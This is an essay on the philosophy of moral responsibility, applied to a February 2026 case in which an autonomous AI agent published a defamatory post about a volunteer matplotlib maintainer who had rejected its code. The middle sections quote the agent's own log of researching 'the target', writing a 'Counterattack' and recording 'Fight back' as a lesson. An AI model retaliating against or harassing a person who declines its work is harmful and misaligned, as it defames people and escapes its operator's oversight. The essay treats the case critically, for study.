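# Whether an AI agent can be morally responsible for publicly attacking a person

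## What it means to be morally responsible, and what an AI agent is

An AI agent is a program that acts on a computer without a person approving each step. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. The person who ran the agent later said he had neither ordered the post nor read it. Can such an agent deserve blame for what it published, and if not, does anyone deserve blame?

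The word "responsible" covers several different relations between a person and an outcome. For example, a customer at a restaurant orders a curry without nuts. The cook, in a hurry, uses the ordinary sauce, which contains nuts, and tells the waiter that the dish is safe. The customer falls ill. The waiter is causally responsible because he served the dish, but he doesn't deserve blame because he had no reason to doubt the cook. The owner was at home asleep, but a court may still hold her legally responsible and order her to pay, because the law in many countries makes employers liable for their staff's carelessness. The cook is morally responsible, which is the kind of responsibility that opens a person to blame or praise.

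The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out that young children cause many things without having the capacities that moral responsibility requires. Showing that an AI agent caused harm is therefore easier than showing that it is morally responsible, which also requires those capacities.

### Control, knowledge and three kinds of blame

Philosophers usually set two conditions on moral responsibility. The control condition requires that the person had the right kind of control over the act. The knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what she was doing and that it was wrong.

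*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the knowledge condition with a man called John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he did not know what he was doing and seems blameless. He also seems blameless if he knew about the treadmill but had no idea that Mary was on it. The entry lists four things he might need to be aware of: the act itself, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and the fact that he could do something else. Philosophers disagree about most of them. On moral significance, some think John must believe that pressing the button is wrong, while others think it is enough that he knows it will hurt Mary, whatever he believes about right and wrong. This dispute matters for any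 being that can describe a harm accurately but may not understand wrongness.

Ignorance does not always clear a person. Suppose John works at the gym and threw away the operating booklet unread, or walked past a sign describing what the button does. Most philosophers would say that his ignorance is his own fault and does not excuse him, or at least not completely. A few argue that if John did not know he was doing something wrong when he threw the booklet away, his ignorance of what the button does is innocent too. By that reasoning, much everyday blame is unjustified. The ordinary view demands more of people, and it clearly applies to anyone who starts a machine and does not check what it does.

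The control condition does not obviously rule out machines just because a program does what its code and inputs make it do. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature also fix everything people do, and many philosophers think people would still be responsible. Harry Frankfurt's 1969 case supports them. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and will interfere with Jones's thinking if he wavers. Jones never wavers. He performs the act for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics dispute the case, mostly by asking how Black could know in advance what Jones would do.

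John Fischer and Mark Ravizza concluded from such cases that control depends on how an act comes about. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their 1998 book, a person under hypnosis lacks control because he would act the same way whatever reasons there were against it. A responsible person acts through a process that is his own and is reasons-responsive, meaning that it can recognise reasons and change his conduct in response. The responsiveness can be imperfect, since ordinary wrongdoers often ignore good reasons, but it must follow a pattern that makes sense. Someone who would turn down a basketball ticket because it cost a thousand dollars, but would buy it at two thousand, does not understand how price works as a reason. Fischer and Ravizza add that some of the reasons a responsible person can recognise must be moral ones.

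Even when a person meets the conditions, it is still an open question what kind of blame they deserve. Suppose a choir conductor turns down a man who auditioned, and that evening he posts a message mocking her in front of all her singers.

One sense of moral responsibility is attributability, which means that an act expresses the agent's own values or attitudes. A spiteful post, for example, shows something spiteful in the person who wrote it. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) illustrates this with two people who step on your foot, one because somebody pushed her and the other because she wants to hurt you. The pain is the same, but only the second act tells you anything about the person and justifies judging her cruel.

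The man may also be answerable for the message, meaning that it is fair to ask him to justify it. Answerability concerns his judgement about what was worth doing. Suppose he thinks that the conductor judged him correctly and that nothing could justify mocking her, but posts the message anyway in a fit of envy. The post still reveals an envious streak, but it does not reveal what he thinks he had reason to do, because he thinks he had no reason to post it. Under the distinction that Shoemaker (2011) drew in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, his act can reflect on his character without his being answerable for it.

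The man is accountable for the post if it is fair for the conductor to resent him, demand an apology and insist that he take it down. Whether that is fair depends partly on facts about him that the other judgements can leave aside. Gary Watson, who separated accountability from attributability in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), thought that we should perhaps moderate this kind of blame where a person's early circumstances made it overwhelmingly hard to learn respect for the standard he broke. If the man grew up in a house where people dealt with disappointment by humiliating others, the post is just as spiteful, but it is less clear that he deserves the conductor's full resentment.

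Smith (2012), in a reply to Shoemaker also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, rejected this split and defended a unified account. Several philosophers hold that if an act is truly attributable to someone, they are open to blame in every sense that matters. If Smith is right, anyone who accepts that an AI agent acted spitefully must also accept that it is open to blame in all these senses, whereas on Shoemaker's account one can call the agent spiteful and still deny that anybody could fairly resent it.

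### Resentment, excuses and exemptions

Most modern work on blame goes back to P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), which began from how much people mind about one another's attitudes. If someone accidentally treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt in a way that you will not resent the accident. Resentment is a response to the quality of will that an act shows, which may be good will, ill will or indifference. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and similar responses reactive attitudes. They rest on a demand that others show us some reasonable degree of regard. We make the same demand on behalf of third parties, and feel indignation when someone flouts it.

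Strawson contrasted this with what he called the objective attitude. To take it towards someone is to see him as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". It can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or forgiveness. You can fight or negotiate with a person you see this way, but you cannot quarrel with him.

The contrast explains two different ways of escaping blame, which Watson later named excuses and exemptions. An excuse, such as "He didn't realise" or "they left him no alternative", removes blame for one act by showing that the injury did not come from the ill will it suggested. The person can still be blamed for other acts. An exemption, such as "He's only a child", concerns the being itself. A three-year-old who tells his grandmother to go away may mean it, but we cannot yet demand from him the regard that we demand from adults, so his parents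 teach him and a sensible grandmother does not resent him.

A dog is a clearer case because it will always be exempt from moral responsibility. When a dog bites the postman, its owner repairs the gate, buys a muzzle or pays for training. She may well shout at the dog, but she would be wrong to expect an apology. The dog can respond to her anger, but it cannot understand the complaint that it wronged the postman or offer a defence.

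How people treat an AI agent does not settle whether it is exempt from moral responsibility. Strawson noticed that we can take the objective attitude even towards normal adults, for a while, as a refuge from the strain of dealing with them. So the fact that engineers speak of fixing or retraining an agent does not prove it exempt. It is harder to say whether resentment, if people sincerely feel it towards a machine, bears on whether the machine is responsible. On Watson's reading of Strawson, our practice of holding one another responsible does not rest on prior facts about responsibility; our idea of responsibility comes from the practice. The usual objection is that this would put any community's habits of blame beyond criticism, including bad ones. R. Jay Wallace agreed that responsibility depends on our practices, but argued that those practices contain a commitment to fairness, by which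 we can judge a particular piece of blame unjustified. On his view, a great many people could resent a machine and all be mistaken.

### How an AI agent works

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. The model calculates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. On its own, it only produces text. It becomes part of an agent when other software turns some of that text into actions.

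Suppose the operator, the person who sets up and runs the agent, types a request to move a dental appointment to Thursday. The software around the model assembles a long document containing a description of who the agent is, notes from earlier sessions, the operator's message, and a list of tools, such as a calendar and an email account, with the format for using each. It sends this document to the model. The model continues the document with text that includes a request, in the right format, to read Thursday's calendar. The software reads the calendar, adds the result to the document and sends everything back to the model. The model's next continuation contains an email to the dentist, which the software sends. The cycle repeats until the model produces text without a tool request. Nobody has to read the email before it is sent, and the software could send an insulting email through the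 same steps.

OpenClaw, the open-source platform on which the MJ Rathbun agent ran, follows this general plan. It began as a weekend project that relayed WhatsApp messages, and the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw as running on the operator's own machine, connecting to fifteen or more messaging services, and working with language models from several companies. Operators can extend it with add-ons written by other users, and the public registry held more than 5,700 of these in early 2026. A plain-text personality file called SOUL.md sets out the agent's character and how it should behave, and a separate store holds a record of its past interactions. These files give the agent its continuity, because the language model keeps no memory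 of earlier sessions and the software has to supply whatever matters from them again as text.

A message can start the cycle, whether it comes from the operator or from someone else on a channel the operator has connected. A timer can also start it without a human prompt. At a set hour, the software sends the model a reminder to look for things to do. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, used such reminders to bring agents back about every four hours, although Weidener and colleagues cite a study that found no reliable four-hour rhythm in the agents' posts.

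When people call such agents autonomous, they mean only that no person approves each step. Philosophers who make autonomy a requirement of responsibility mean something stronger, roughly that a person governs her actions by her own values. Neither kind of autonomy requires the other. A prisoner who needs a guard's permission to cross a corridor may still be fully autonomous in the philosophers' sense, and an agent that runs all night unsupervised may have no autonomy of that kind.

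It is uncertain how strong the strong kind must be. Williams (2022), in *Can Machines Be Morally Responsible?*, suggests that a machine might qualify if it could reach decisions that did not reduce to the inputs and parameters that humans gave it. That standard may be too high for anyone if it is read strictly. Galen Strawson argued in 1994 that people choose as they do because of how they already are, and that nobody chose that from the beginning, so no human being is ultimately responsible for anything. Whatever the right standard is, the absence of human approval for a post cannot by itself show that the agent meets it.

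### The answers on offer

Some philosophers hold that an AI agent cannot deserve blame at all. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that only the human participants are accountable. A more capable model would not change this, he argues, because accountability requires standing within a human practice, which no capacity confers by itself. Altehenger and colleagues disagree, at least about attributability. They think some current or near-future AI systems can show a lack of good will through what they do, and that this is enough to make them blameworthy in that sense.

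Another approach starts from the purposes of blame. Blaming someone can register a protest, show which norms the blamer stands by, or start an argument about what happened. If blaming a machine can also do these things, there may be reason to blame it. Many people would rather blame whoever built the agent or set it running. For systems that are not themselves responsible, Williams considers a compensation fund, a rule that the person relying on the system answers for it, and a duty on its makers to pay or to retrain it, and expects the right arrangement to combine them. Someone could accept such an arrangement and still think the agent was spiteful. Someone could also doubt that the people involved had enough control and knowledge to deserve all the blame the harm seems to warrant, and doubt that the agent can bear the rest. Philosophers say there is a responsibility gap when blame seems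 fitting but nobody meets the conditions for bearing it.

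## The February 2026 attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Volunteers maintain it, and people download it about 130 million times a month. One of those volunteers, Shambaugh (2026), provides much of the evidence about the attack in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and three follow-up posts.

By early 2026, Matplotlib's maintainers were receiving more poor contributions made with AI coding tools than they could easily review. They responded by requiring a human in the loop for any new code, meaning a person who could show that they understood the change. The project's *Contributing guide* already restricted generative AI in November 2025. It asked for "authentic engagement" and barred contributors from posting a language model's output as comments on GitHub, where the project keeps its code and discusses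 changes.

The task MJ Rathbun chose was also one the maintainers were keeping for beginners. Shambaugh had found that some of matplotlib's code would run faster if it used a different function to combine arrays of numbers. He wrote up the problem, described the solution and ran the speed tests, which he said took longer than making the change himself would have. He wanted a new programmer to learn how the project works by making a small but real contribution.

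### The rejection and the post

The agent submitted its change as pull request 31132, a proposal that matplotlib adopt its code. *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a blog post dated 10 February, describes the work. The agent had written a script to replace the slow function in all 52 places, across 20 files. Matplotlib's automatic tests failed almost immediately because the replacement cannot handle some combinations of arrays. The agent then cut the change down to nine replacements in four files, and the tests passed. In the post, which is not hostile to anyone, the agent listed some lessons, such as testing on its own machine first, and planned to wait for the maintainers' review.

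Shambaugh closed the request with the explanation that the issue was "intended for human contributors". For him this was routine.

On 11 February the agent published a post of about 1,100 words called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It accused Shambaugh of prejudice and guessed at the feelings behind his decision, chiefly that he felt threatened by AI. The agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the wider internet for personal information, which it used to argue that he was "better than this". Shambaugh says that the post ignored the context of his decision and presented invented details as true. He calls it defamatory.

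The agent then went back to the closed pull request and left a comment addressing the maintainer by his username. The comment linked to the post and ended, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the comment on his blog.

In a second post dated the same day, *Two Hours of War*, Rathbun (2026) described what it had done. It had looked up Shambaugh's GitHub account and searched for his earlier pull requests, using commands it labelled "Research the target". It counted at least seven performance improvements that the project had accepted from him. It then decided to accuse him of hypocrisy because he had gained a 25% speed-up with one of his own changes but had closed a pull request that offered 36%. Under the heading "Counterattack", it recorded that it had written a "scathing" post, published it, linked to it from the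 pull request and made it "a permanent public record".

The agent also listed the obstacles it had met, all of them technical. It had needed the full path to a command, it had saved the post in two folders, and its first comment had contained a broken link, so it deleted the comment and posted a corrected one. The lessons it recorded included "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". It planned to watch whether Shambaugh responded or "doubles down", and to consider appealing to the other maintainers. It also planned to keep contributing code and to document future incidents to "build a case for AI contributor rights".

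This log supports the view that the agent acted deliberately. The steps follow a sensible order, each serves the aim of putting pressure on one man, and the agent fixed the link when it failed. But a language model produced the reasons in the log after the event, in the same format of actions, lessons and next steps that it had used the day before for a problem with arrays. The log is also unreliable about the code. It mentions changes in three places across three files, while the earlier post mentioned nine places across four files. Other people could check the publication and the comment from their public traces, but the only evidence for the motives is the agent's own account.

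The agent complained mainly that nobody had judged its code on merit. When the maintainers discussed the merits, they decided the speed gain was too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine. They would not have merged the change no matter who had written it.

### The personality file

OpenClaw supplies a default personality file that includes the words "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." MJ Rathbun's version, which the operator later published, keeps the first sentence and continues with "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!"

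Most of the file is about the agent's manner. The agent should answer without pleasantries, hold strong opinions, be funny, and swear when it suits the moment. It should try to work things out before asking for help. It should be a coding agent that people would want to use, and "not a slop programmer". It should also support free speech and the First Amendment to the US Constitution.

The line closest to the attack is "Don't stand down", which is followed by "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you. Push back when necessary." The agent had described the closing of its request as discrimination, and these sentences offer an agent in that position both an interpretation of the situation and a response. Another line, "Call things out", is less clear. In context it is about warning someone who is about to do something dumb, but it is easy to read more broadly.

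Other lines in the file encourage restraint. The instructions under the heading "The Only Real Rule" are "Don't be an asshole" and not to leak private information. The file also calls for "charm over cruelty" and requires brevity, with one-sentence answers where one sentence is enough. A person who received these instructions and then published 1,100 words about a volunteer's supposed insecurities would have broken most of them. But the only real rule is followed by "Everything else is fair game", and the file gives no guidance on what to do when pushing back conflicts with being decent.

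Shambaugh was struck by how unremarkable the file is. People usually have to jailbreak a language model to make it misbehave, which means getting round its safety training with elaborate role-play or strings of odd symbols. He found no sign of that here. Theahura, a blogger he quotes, called the configuration "very tame" and pointed out that nobody had told the agent to be malicious. If they are right, the operator could have written most of this file without wanting or even imagining an attack.

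The operator may not have written the whole file. Like the default version, it invites the agent to revise it and says the agent should tell the user when it does. The operator said he didn't know when "Don't stand down" and the passage on free speech were added or changed. Shambaugh thinks some lines read like a model's prose and others are plainly human, including the misspelt "God" sentence and the request to support the "1st ammendment". The latter is part of the free speech passage, so a human probably typed at least some of that passage. "Don't stand down" contains no similar clue about who wrote it.

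### The operator's account

The operator came forward six days after the attack, in an anonymous post on the agent's blog. He described the whole thing as a kind of social experiment to see whether an AI agent could help with scientific software. He had told the agent to find and fix bugs in such software and submit the fixes. He had also told it to set its own timed reminders for nearly everything, including checking for mentions of itself and replying to comments, and to blog often about its work so that he could read what it was doing instead of getting messages.

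The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and switched between models from several companies so that no single company saw everything the agent did. These precautions protected him but did not limit what the agent could publish about other people.

By his account, he supervised the agent very little. His messages were five to ten words long, such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, he usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

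In the only statement he has given, he wrote that he had not instructed the agent to go after Shambaugh's GitHub profile and had not reviewed the post before it went up. Between these two denials, he wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is probably a slip for "did not", since it makes little sense otherwise. He says that after the agent linked to its post and told him about the negative reactions, he replied only "you should act more professional".

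If all of this is true, the operator did not order the attack, but he had set up the agent so that he would not know about it in advance, by giving it a public blog and a standing instruction to handle disagreements without him. Once the agent told him about the bad reception, he had a reason to read what it had posted. The agent nevertheless ran for six days after the attack. It published an apology during that time, but The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reported that it was still submitting code to other projects. The operator has not explained why he left it on.

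The operator's own apology was conditional. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes it as "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

### How far the agent acted alone

Shambaugh has argued that it hardly matters whether the operator directed the attack, because either way personal harassment has become easy to produce and hard to trace. That is reasonable if the concern is future victims, but the operator's role matters a great deal for blame. An operator who ordered the post would have used a new kind of tool to smear someone, and few people would blame the agent for that.

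The best physical evidence is a record of when the agent was active, which Shambaugh extracted from GitHub with help from a reader, Robert Lehmann. Shambaugh found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack about eight hours in. A person could hardly have kept that up by hand, but an operator can send a running agent a one-line message at any hour, and GitHub would have no record of it.

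After the operator came forward, Shambaugh estimated the odds of three explanations. He put a 75% chance on the agent having acted autonomously, writing and publishing the post without anyone instructing it or approving the text. He put a 20% chance on the operator having told the agent to attack, or having foreseen the attack and let it happen, and a 5% chance on a human having pretended to be an AI.

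He gives several reasons for the 75%. The agent already had a blog and a working way to post to it, and everything it did on GitHub went through the same command-line tool. It produced two posts of about a thousand words, with research and obvious factual errors, faster than a person could have done by hand. The posts have the dashes, headings and uniformly serious tone that he associates with AI text, while the operator's own statement wanders and contains spelling mistakes. The operator's statement also uses curly apostrophes, as a word processor would, and the agent's posts use straight ones.

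These points are strong evidence against a human impostor. They are much less useful for showing whether the agent acted alone or followed an order, because an agent told to hit back would also have written quickly, in the same style and with the same apostrophes. Shambaugh's evidence that it acted alone is weaker. There was little reason to expect the post to go viral. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't look like the work of a troll. The operator denied giving an order and eventually came forward. The agent commented on GitHub that it had received corrective guidance only after the incident, but in the same comment it claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh thought the comment too confused to deserve much weight.

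The personality file in the operator's statement also matches one that the agent posted, apart from some missing lines at the end, and he counts this as evidence. It is weak evidence, because the operator could publish on the agent's blog and might have supplied both files.

Sources disagree about whether anyone was monitoring the agent. Financial Express' *It got rejected. Then it wrote a hit piece* treats the apology as a sign that somebody was. Shambaugh concludes that nobody was, because the attack stayed online after the apology and an attentive operator would presumably have taken it down. Both facts would fit the operator's account that he was reading the agent's messages, told it to be more professional, and did nothing else.

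Within the 75%, Shambaugh distinguishes two ways the agent could have come to act as it did. The operator may have written a combative personality file, in which case the attack was a foreseeable result of carelessness even if he never intended it. Or the agent may have gradually rewritten the file, partly under the influence of what it read on Moltbook, a network for agents where the operator said it had spent time early on. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator wrote a few lines and the agent added some of its own. He suspects that once the story spread, the operator was too interested in his experiment to stop it.

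The 20% for a directed attack mostly reflects how little anyone can confirm. The operator is anonymous and could have sent instructions at any time during the 59 hours. He may have invented his statement, including the personality file. Given the excitement about OpenClaw, he might have enjoyed pretending that his agent had acted on its own. His six-day silence and half-hearted apology don't suggest an accident that he regretted. Money was another possible motive, because somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story spread on the forum Hacker News, though Shambaugh thinks this was probably the work of opportunists with no connection to the operator.

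His evidence for the remaining 5% is that no such attack had happened before and that humans do pose as AI agents. He cites an early Tsinghua University study that estimated humans were behind 54% of the activity on Moltbook. He notes that it is unclear whether those humans typed the posts themselves or prompted their agents to write them.

These odds are Shambaugh's own judgement, and before he heard from the operator he had already written that the agent had more than likely acted without instructions. Still, he lists the evidence against his view at length, and an independent investigator would have had little more to work with. Three records would settle most of the matter: the messages between the operator and the agent, the full log of the agent's session, and the edit history of the personality file. Shambaugh asked for the edit history before anyone had come forward. None of the three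 is public, and nobody can question the operator or examine his machine while he stays anonymous.

### The harm

Two days after the attack, Shambaugh estimated, without counting, that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online took the agent's side. He noticed these comments mainly where people had linked directly to the agent's blog, and less where readers had started from his own post or the full GitHub discussion. He thought the agent's post persuaded people because it was well made and emotionally compelling and because hardly anyone has time to check every accusation they read, not because they were foolish.

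News coverage of the attack then did Shambaugh further harm when the technology site Ars Technica published a story containing quotations he had never written. He guessed that an AI tool had made them up because his blog blocks automated visitors. Ars Technica admitted that AI had generated the quotations and took the story down, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh knew whom to complain to and got a correction within days. He could not get one from the agent's operator, because nobody knew then who that was.

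The maintainer was better prepared than most people. He recognised at once that the author was an AI agent, so he did not have to wonder whether an obsessive stranger might come to his house. He had already removed his details from data brokers and frozen his credit reports. He also had the time and skill to write a long public reply, most of which he drafted on the day of the attack. Even so, he wrote in an online discussion that the affair had upended his life, though he did not expect lasting damage.

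The attack failed to get the code accepted, and the maintainer called it "ineffectual" partly for that reason. But he warned that it would work today against "the right person". His other fears may never come true. For instance, an employer might ask a chatbot to screen his job application, and it might find the post and report that he is a prejudiced hypocrite.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep its account online as a public record. The account then became inactive. By June 2026 the maintainers had made their rules more explicit, and Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now forbids bots and agents from interacting directly with the project by raising issues, submitting code or commenting. The maintainers close any AI-generated pull request for a beginners' task, and they hold contributors responsible for whatever their AI tools produce. In November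 2026 Matias (2026) was still citing Shambaugh's case when he asked on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment. He expected both directed and unintended harassment of this kind to become more common.

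## The case that such an agent cannot be blamed

People who deny that MJ Rathbun can deserve blame disagree about why. Some think it feels nothing, or that it never means what it publishes. Others think its character belongs to whoever wrote it, or that nobody could punish it. A person can accept any one of these arguments without the others, and they do not all rule out the same kind of blame.

### Feeling

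In philosophy of mind, a "zombie" is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves exactly like one, but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that such a being could not be a moral agent, because moral agency requires sentience, by which she means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Since algorithms are not sentient, she concludes that they are not moral agents and that blaming them makes no sense.

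Véliz requires sentience because she thinks nobody can act for a moral reason without it. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason the woman gave, since it has never felt pain. Similarly, when a robot carries someone's shopping, the heavy bags trigger an instruction, and the person's aching arms do not matter to the robot. People can care about kinds of pain they have never felt, as when someone who has never given birth wants to help a woman in labour. But a being that has never felt anything, she argues, has values only in the sense of "items on a list", perhaps with a numerical weight for each.

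If this is right, MJ Rathbun could describe humiliation accurately, and produce words that humiliate a man, without grasping why that is a reason to stop. It also could not feel guilty afterwards, so it would have expressed remorse in its apology without feeling any.

Véliz finds some support in psychopaths, who are often intelligent and can report what other people think is wrong, but show no real guilt or sympathy. Several philosophers deny that psychopaths are full moral agents. Véliz accepts that sentience is therefore not enough for moral agency, since psychopaths do feel pain. But she argues that they lack moral emotions, and that a being with no feelings would lack them too. She also cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous.

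*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) gives the best reply, arguing that a being without experiences could understand morality well enough to be responsible. Only those who have been in pain can grasp one part of the concept of pain, but anyone can learn, without having felt pain, that people in pain want it to stop, that it changes how they act, and that causing it is bad. We use this second kind of knowledge when we think about someone else's pain. Nobody can imagine what suffering is like for an octopus, yet people understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. Semler also borrows a test of understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow somebody else's explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar act, and none of these abilities obviously requires feeling.

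Véliz could answer that the person who worries about the octopus has felt pain herself and draws on that experience to understand the animal. Semler's examples nearly all concern people who feel something, and she admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. Semler responds that ordinary sadness does not enable anyone to understand severe depression, which suggests that people don't reach that understanding by extending their own experience. This seems too quick, because ordinary sadness may still help someone understand depression a little.

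Even so, it is unclear why understanding all of morality should require some experience of pain. Much of what Shambaugh objected to in the post, such as the invented details, had little to do with pain. Someone could understand why inventing them is unfair just as she understands why a false invoice is unfair, and it is hard to say what feeling she would need to do so.

Guilt is harder to replace. Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers to compensate the victim. She sees no reason to deny that it is responsible merely because it does not know what being harmed feels like. But she concedes that this will not convince people who hold emotion-centred theories of responsibility, such as Strawson's. If blame is partly a demand that the wrongdoer feel the wrong, then blaming the zombie means demanding something it cannot do.

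It is also unsettled whether language models feel anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2020 survey in which about 3% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, and 82% rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, but 25% that they would exist by 2034. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, added new evidence in July 2026. It found that a model has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. When the researchers suppressed this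 set, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly at complex reasoning. This arrangement resembles the brain's "global workspace", which, on one influential theory, makes information conscious by sharing it among many separate processes. The researchers took no position on whether the model has experiences. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) was written at Anthropic's invitation. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, thought the model's organisation was not far from the one underlying consciousness in brains, but stressed that it has no body to signal pleasure or pain. Patrick Butlin and three other researchers called the findings the most significant evidence of consciousness that this kind of research had yet produced, but remained very uncertain whether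 models have any experience. Even a conscious model might not feel pleasure or pain, the feelings that Véliz requires.

If Véliz is right that sentience is necessary, MJ Rathbun probably deserves no blame of any kind, because a being that isn't sentient has no values for its acts to express. Semler has shown that this requirement needs more defence than it usually gets, but not that it is false. The argument is most convincing about accountability, where the wrongdoer's guilt matters most to those who blame.

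### Meaning and commitment

An agent might understand wrongness in Semler's sense and still not stand behind anything it writes. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are in this position:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. To commit itself, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard its actions as its own.
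3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor that capacity, so they lack this kind of free will.
5. Language models are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet uses "commitment" to mean something a person can later defend or disown. A man who deliberately deceives a friend has committed himself to a course of action, however bad, but if he injures the friend during an epileptic seizure, he has made no such commitment and we do not blame him.

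Intentionality, in philosophy, means being about something. When a woman sees a dog in a yard and thinks that it is there, her thought is about the dog whether or not anyone else interprets it. A thermometer that displays 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way. The woman is mistaken if there is no dog, but a thermometer that displays 22°C in a cold room is only broken. Keshet calls the woman's kind of intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived, and he thinks a language model's output has only the derived kind. On this view, the word "prejudice" in MJ Rathbun's post was an accusation against Shambaugh only because people read it as one.

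Keshet bases his argument on how the models work. The software usually draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same request can produce different text each time. Keshet denies that this is choosing. In his view, an act belongs to an agent because the agent stands behind it, not because the act is unpredictable. Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but he does not count this as deliberation, because the same process generates the reasoning. He also relies on older arguments by John Searle and Stevan Harnad that a system which only manipulates symbols, without contact with the things they stand for, never grasps what they mean.

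Luciano Floridi's account of AI as "agency without intelligence" allows one to accept much of this and still say that MJ Rathbun acted. Floridi holds that a system can carry out a task successfully without the intelligence a person would need for it. In earlier work with J. W. Sanders, which Véliz discusses, he called an artificial agent morally accountable for any good or evil it is the source of, but reserved responsibility for agents with the right mental states. Accountability in their sense is close to causal responsibility. MJ Rathbun could then be the agent that published the attack without having a mind or being to blame. Véliz objects that calling something a moral agent already treats it as open to praise or blame. On either usage, Floridi's account does not support blaming the agent.

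Keshet is right that randomness is not choice, but this gives his conclusion little support. As he mentions, the software can take the most probable word every time. An agent that ran this way would write without randomness, but it would be just as unclear whether it meant its accusations.

A description of how the software picks each word also leaves out part of what leads up to the choice. The probabilities come from an enormous calculation, part of which might amount to weighing reasons. A scientist could describe a person's speech using only nerve cells and muscles, and that description would not mention commitments either. This objection is pressed by functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role in a system, whether the system is made of cells or computer chips. Keshet replies that a model could match a person's inputs and outputs without its states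 meaning anything to it. But functionalists are concerned with the causes between input and output, so his reply mostly does not address their view.

His account of training is also incomplete. He writes that models learn by predicting the next word of existing text and that sampling plays no part in their training. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Anthropic trains models this way, and Gurnee and colleagues took ten thousand tasks from its training environments. A model trained this way has learned partly from the results of its own output, but it does not follow that the model is committed to any of that output.

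A model's words may also have some connection to things outside language. Freire and colleagues describe a model that learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, yet developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered this representation, the model's moves changed. Freire and colleagues caution that such a representation may still fall short of understanding.

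Keshet is more persuasive about whether a model owns what it writes. A model can write in one conversation that people should keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, and it has no standpoint that would require it to reconcile the two. MJ Rathbun left its attack online after apologising for it. Someone who meant the apology would have taken the post down or explained why not. People also apologise and change nothing, but we blame them for that because we think they could have meant the apology.

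Gurnee and colleagues found a hint of something like ownership. They made Claude Sonnet 4.5 begin an answer by choosing an option it had rejected when free to choose. The word "BUT" then became much more prominent in its internal representations than when they made it begin with a plain factual error. In 88% of cases, however, the model still argued for the option, and a trace of conflict that doesn't change the answer is less than Keshet asks for.

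Fenoglio's argument that accountability requires having standing in a human practice also applies to commitment. He thinks that making a commitment means holding a position among people who can challenge what one says, impose sanctions and stop treating one as entitled to say it. No test of a model's behaviour could reveal such a position, though he leaves open whether future institutions could give one to software. But people can deny someone a position unjustly. A community may refuse to listen to some of its members, but those members still make promises and can still do wrong by breaking them. So it matters what an agent is like as well as how people treat it.

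These arguments give good reason to doubt that MJ Rathbun stood behind its post, but they do not show that a language model could never do so. Showing that would require Keshet's claim about intrinsic meaning, for which he relies mostly on Searle and Harnad.

### Values that someone else installed

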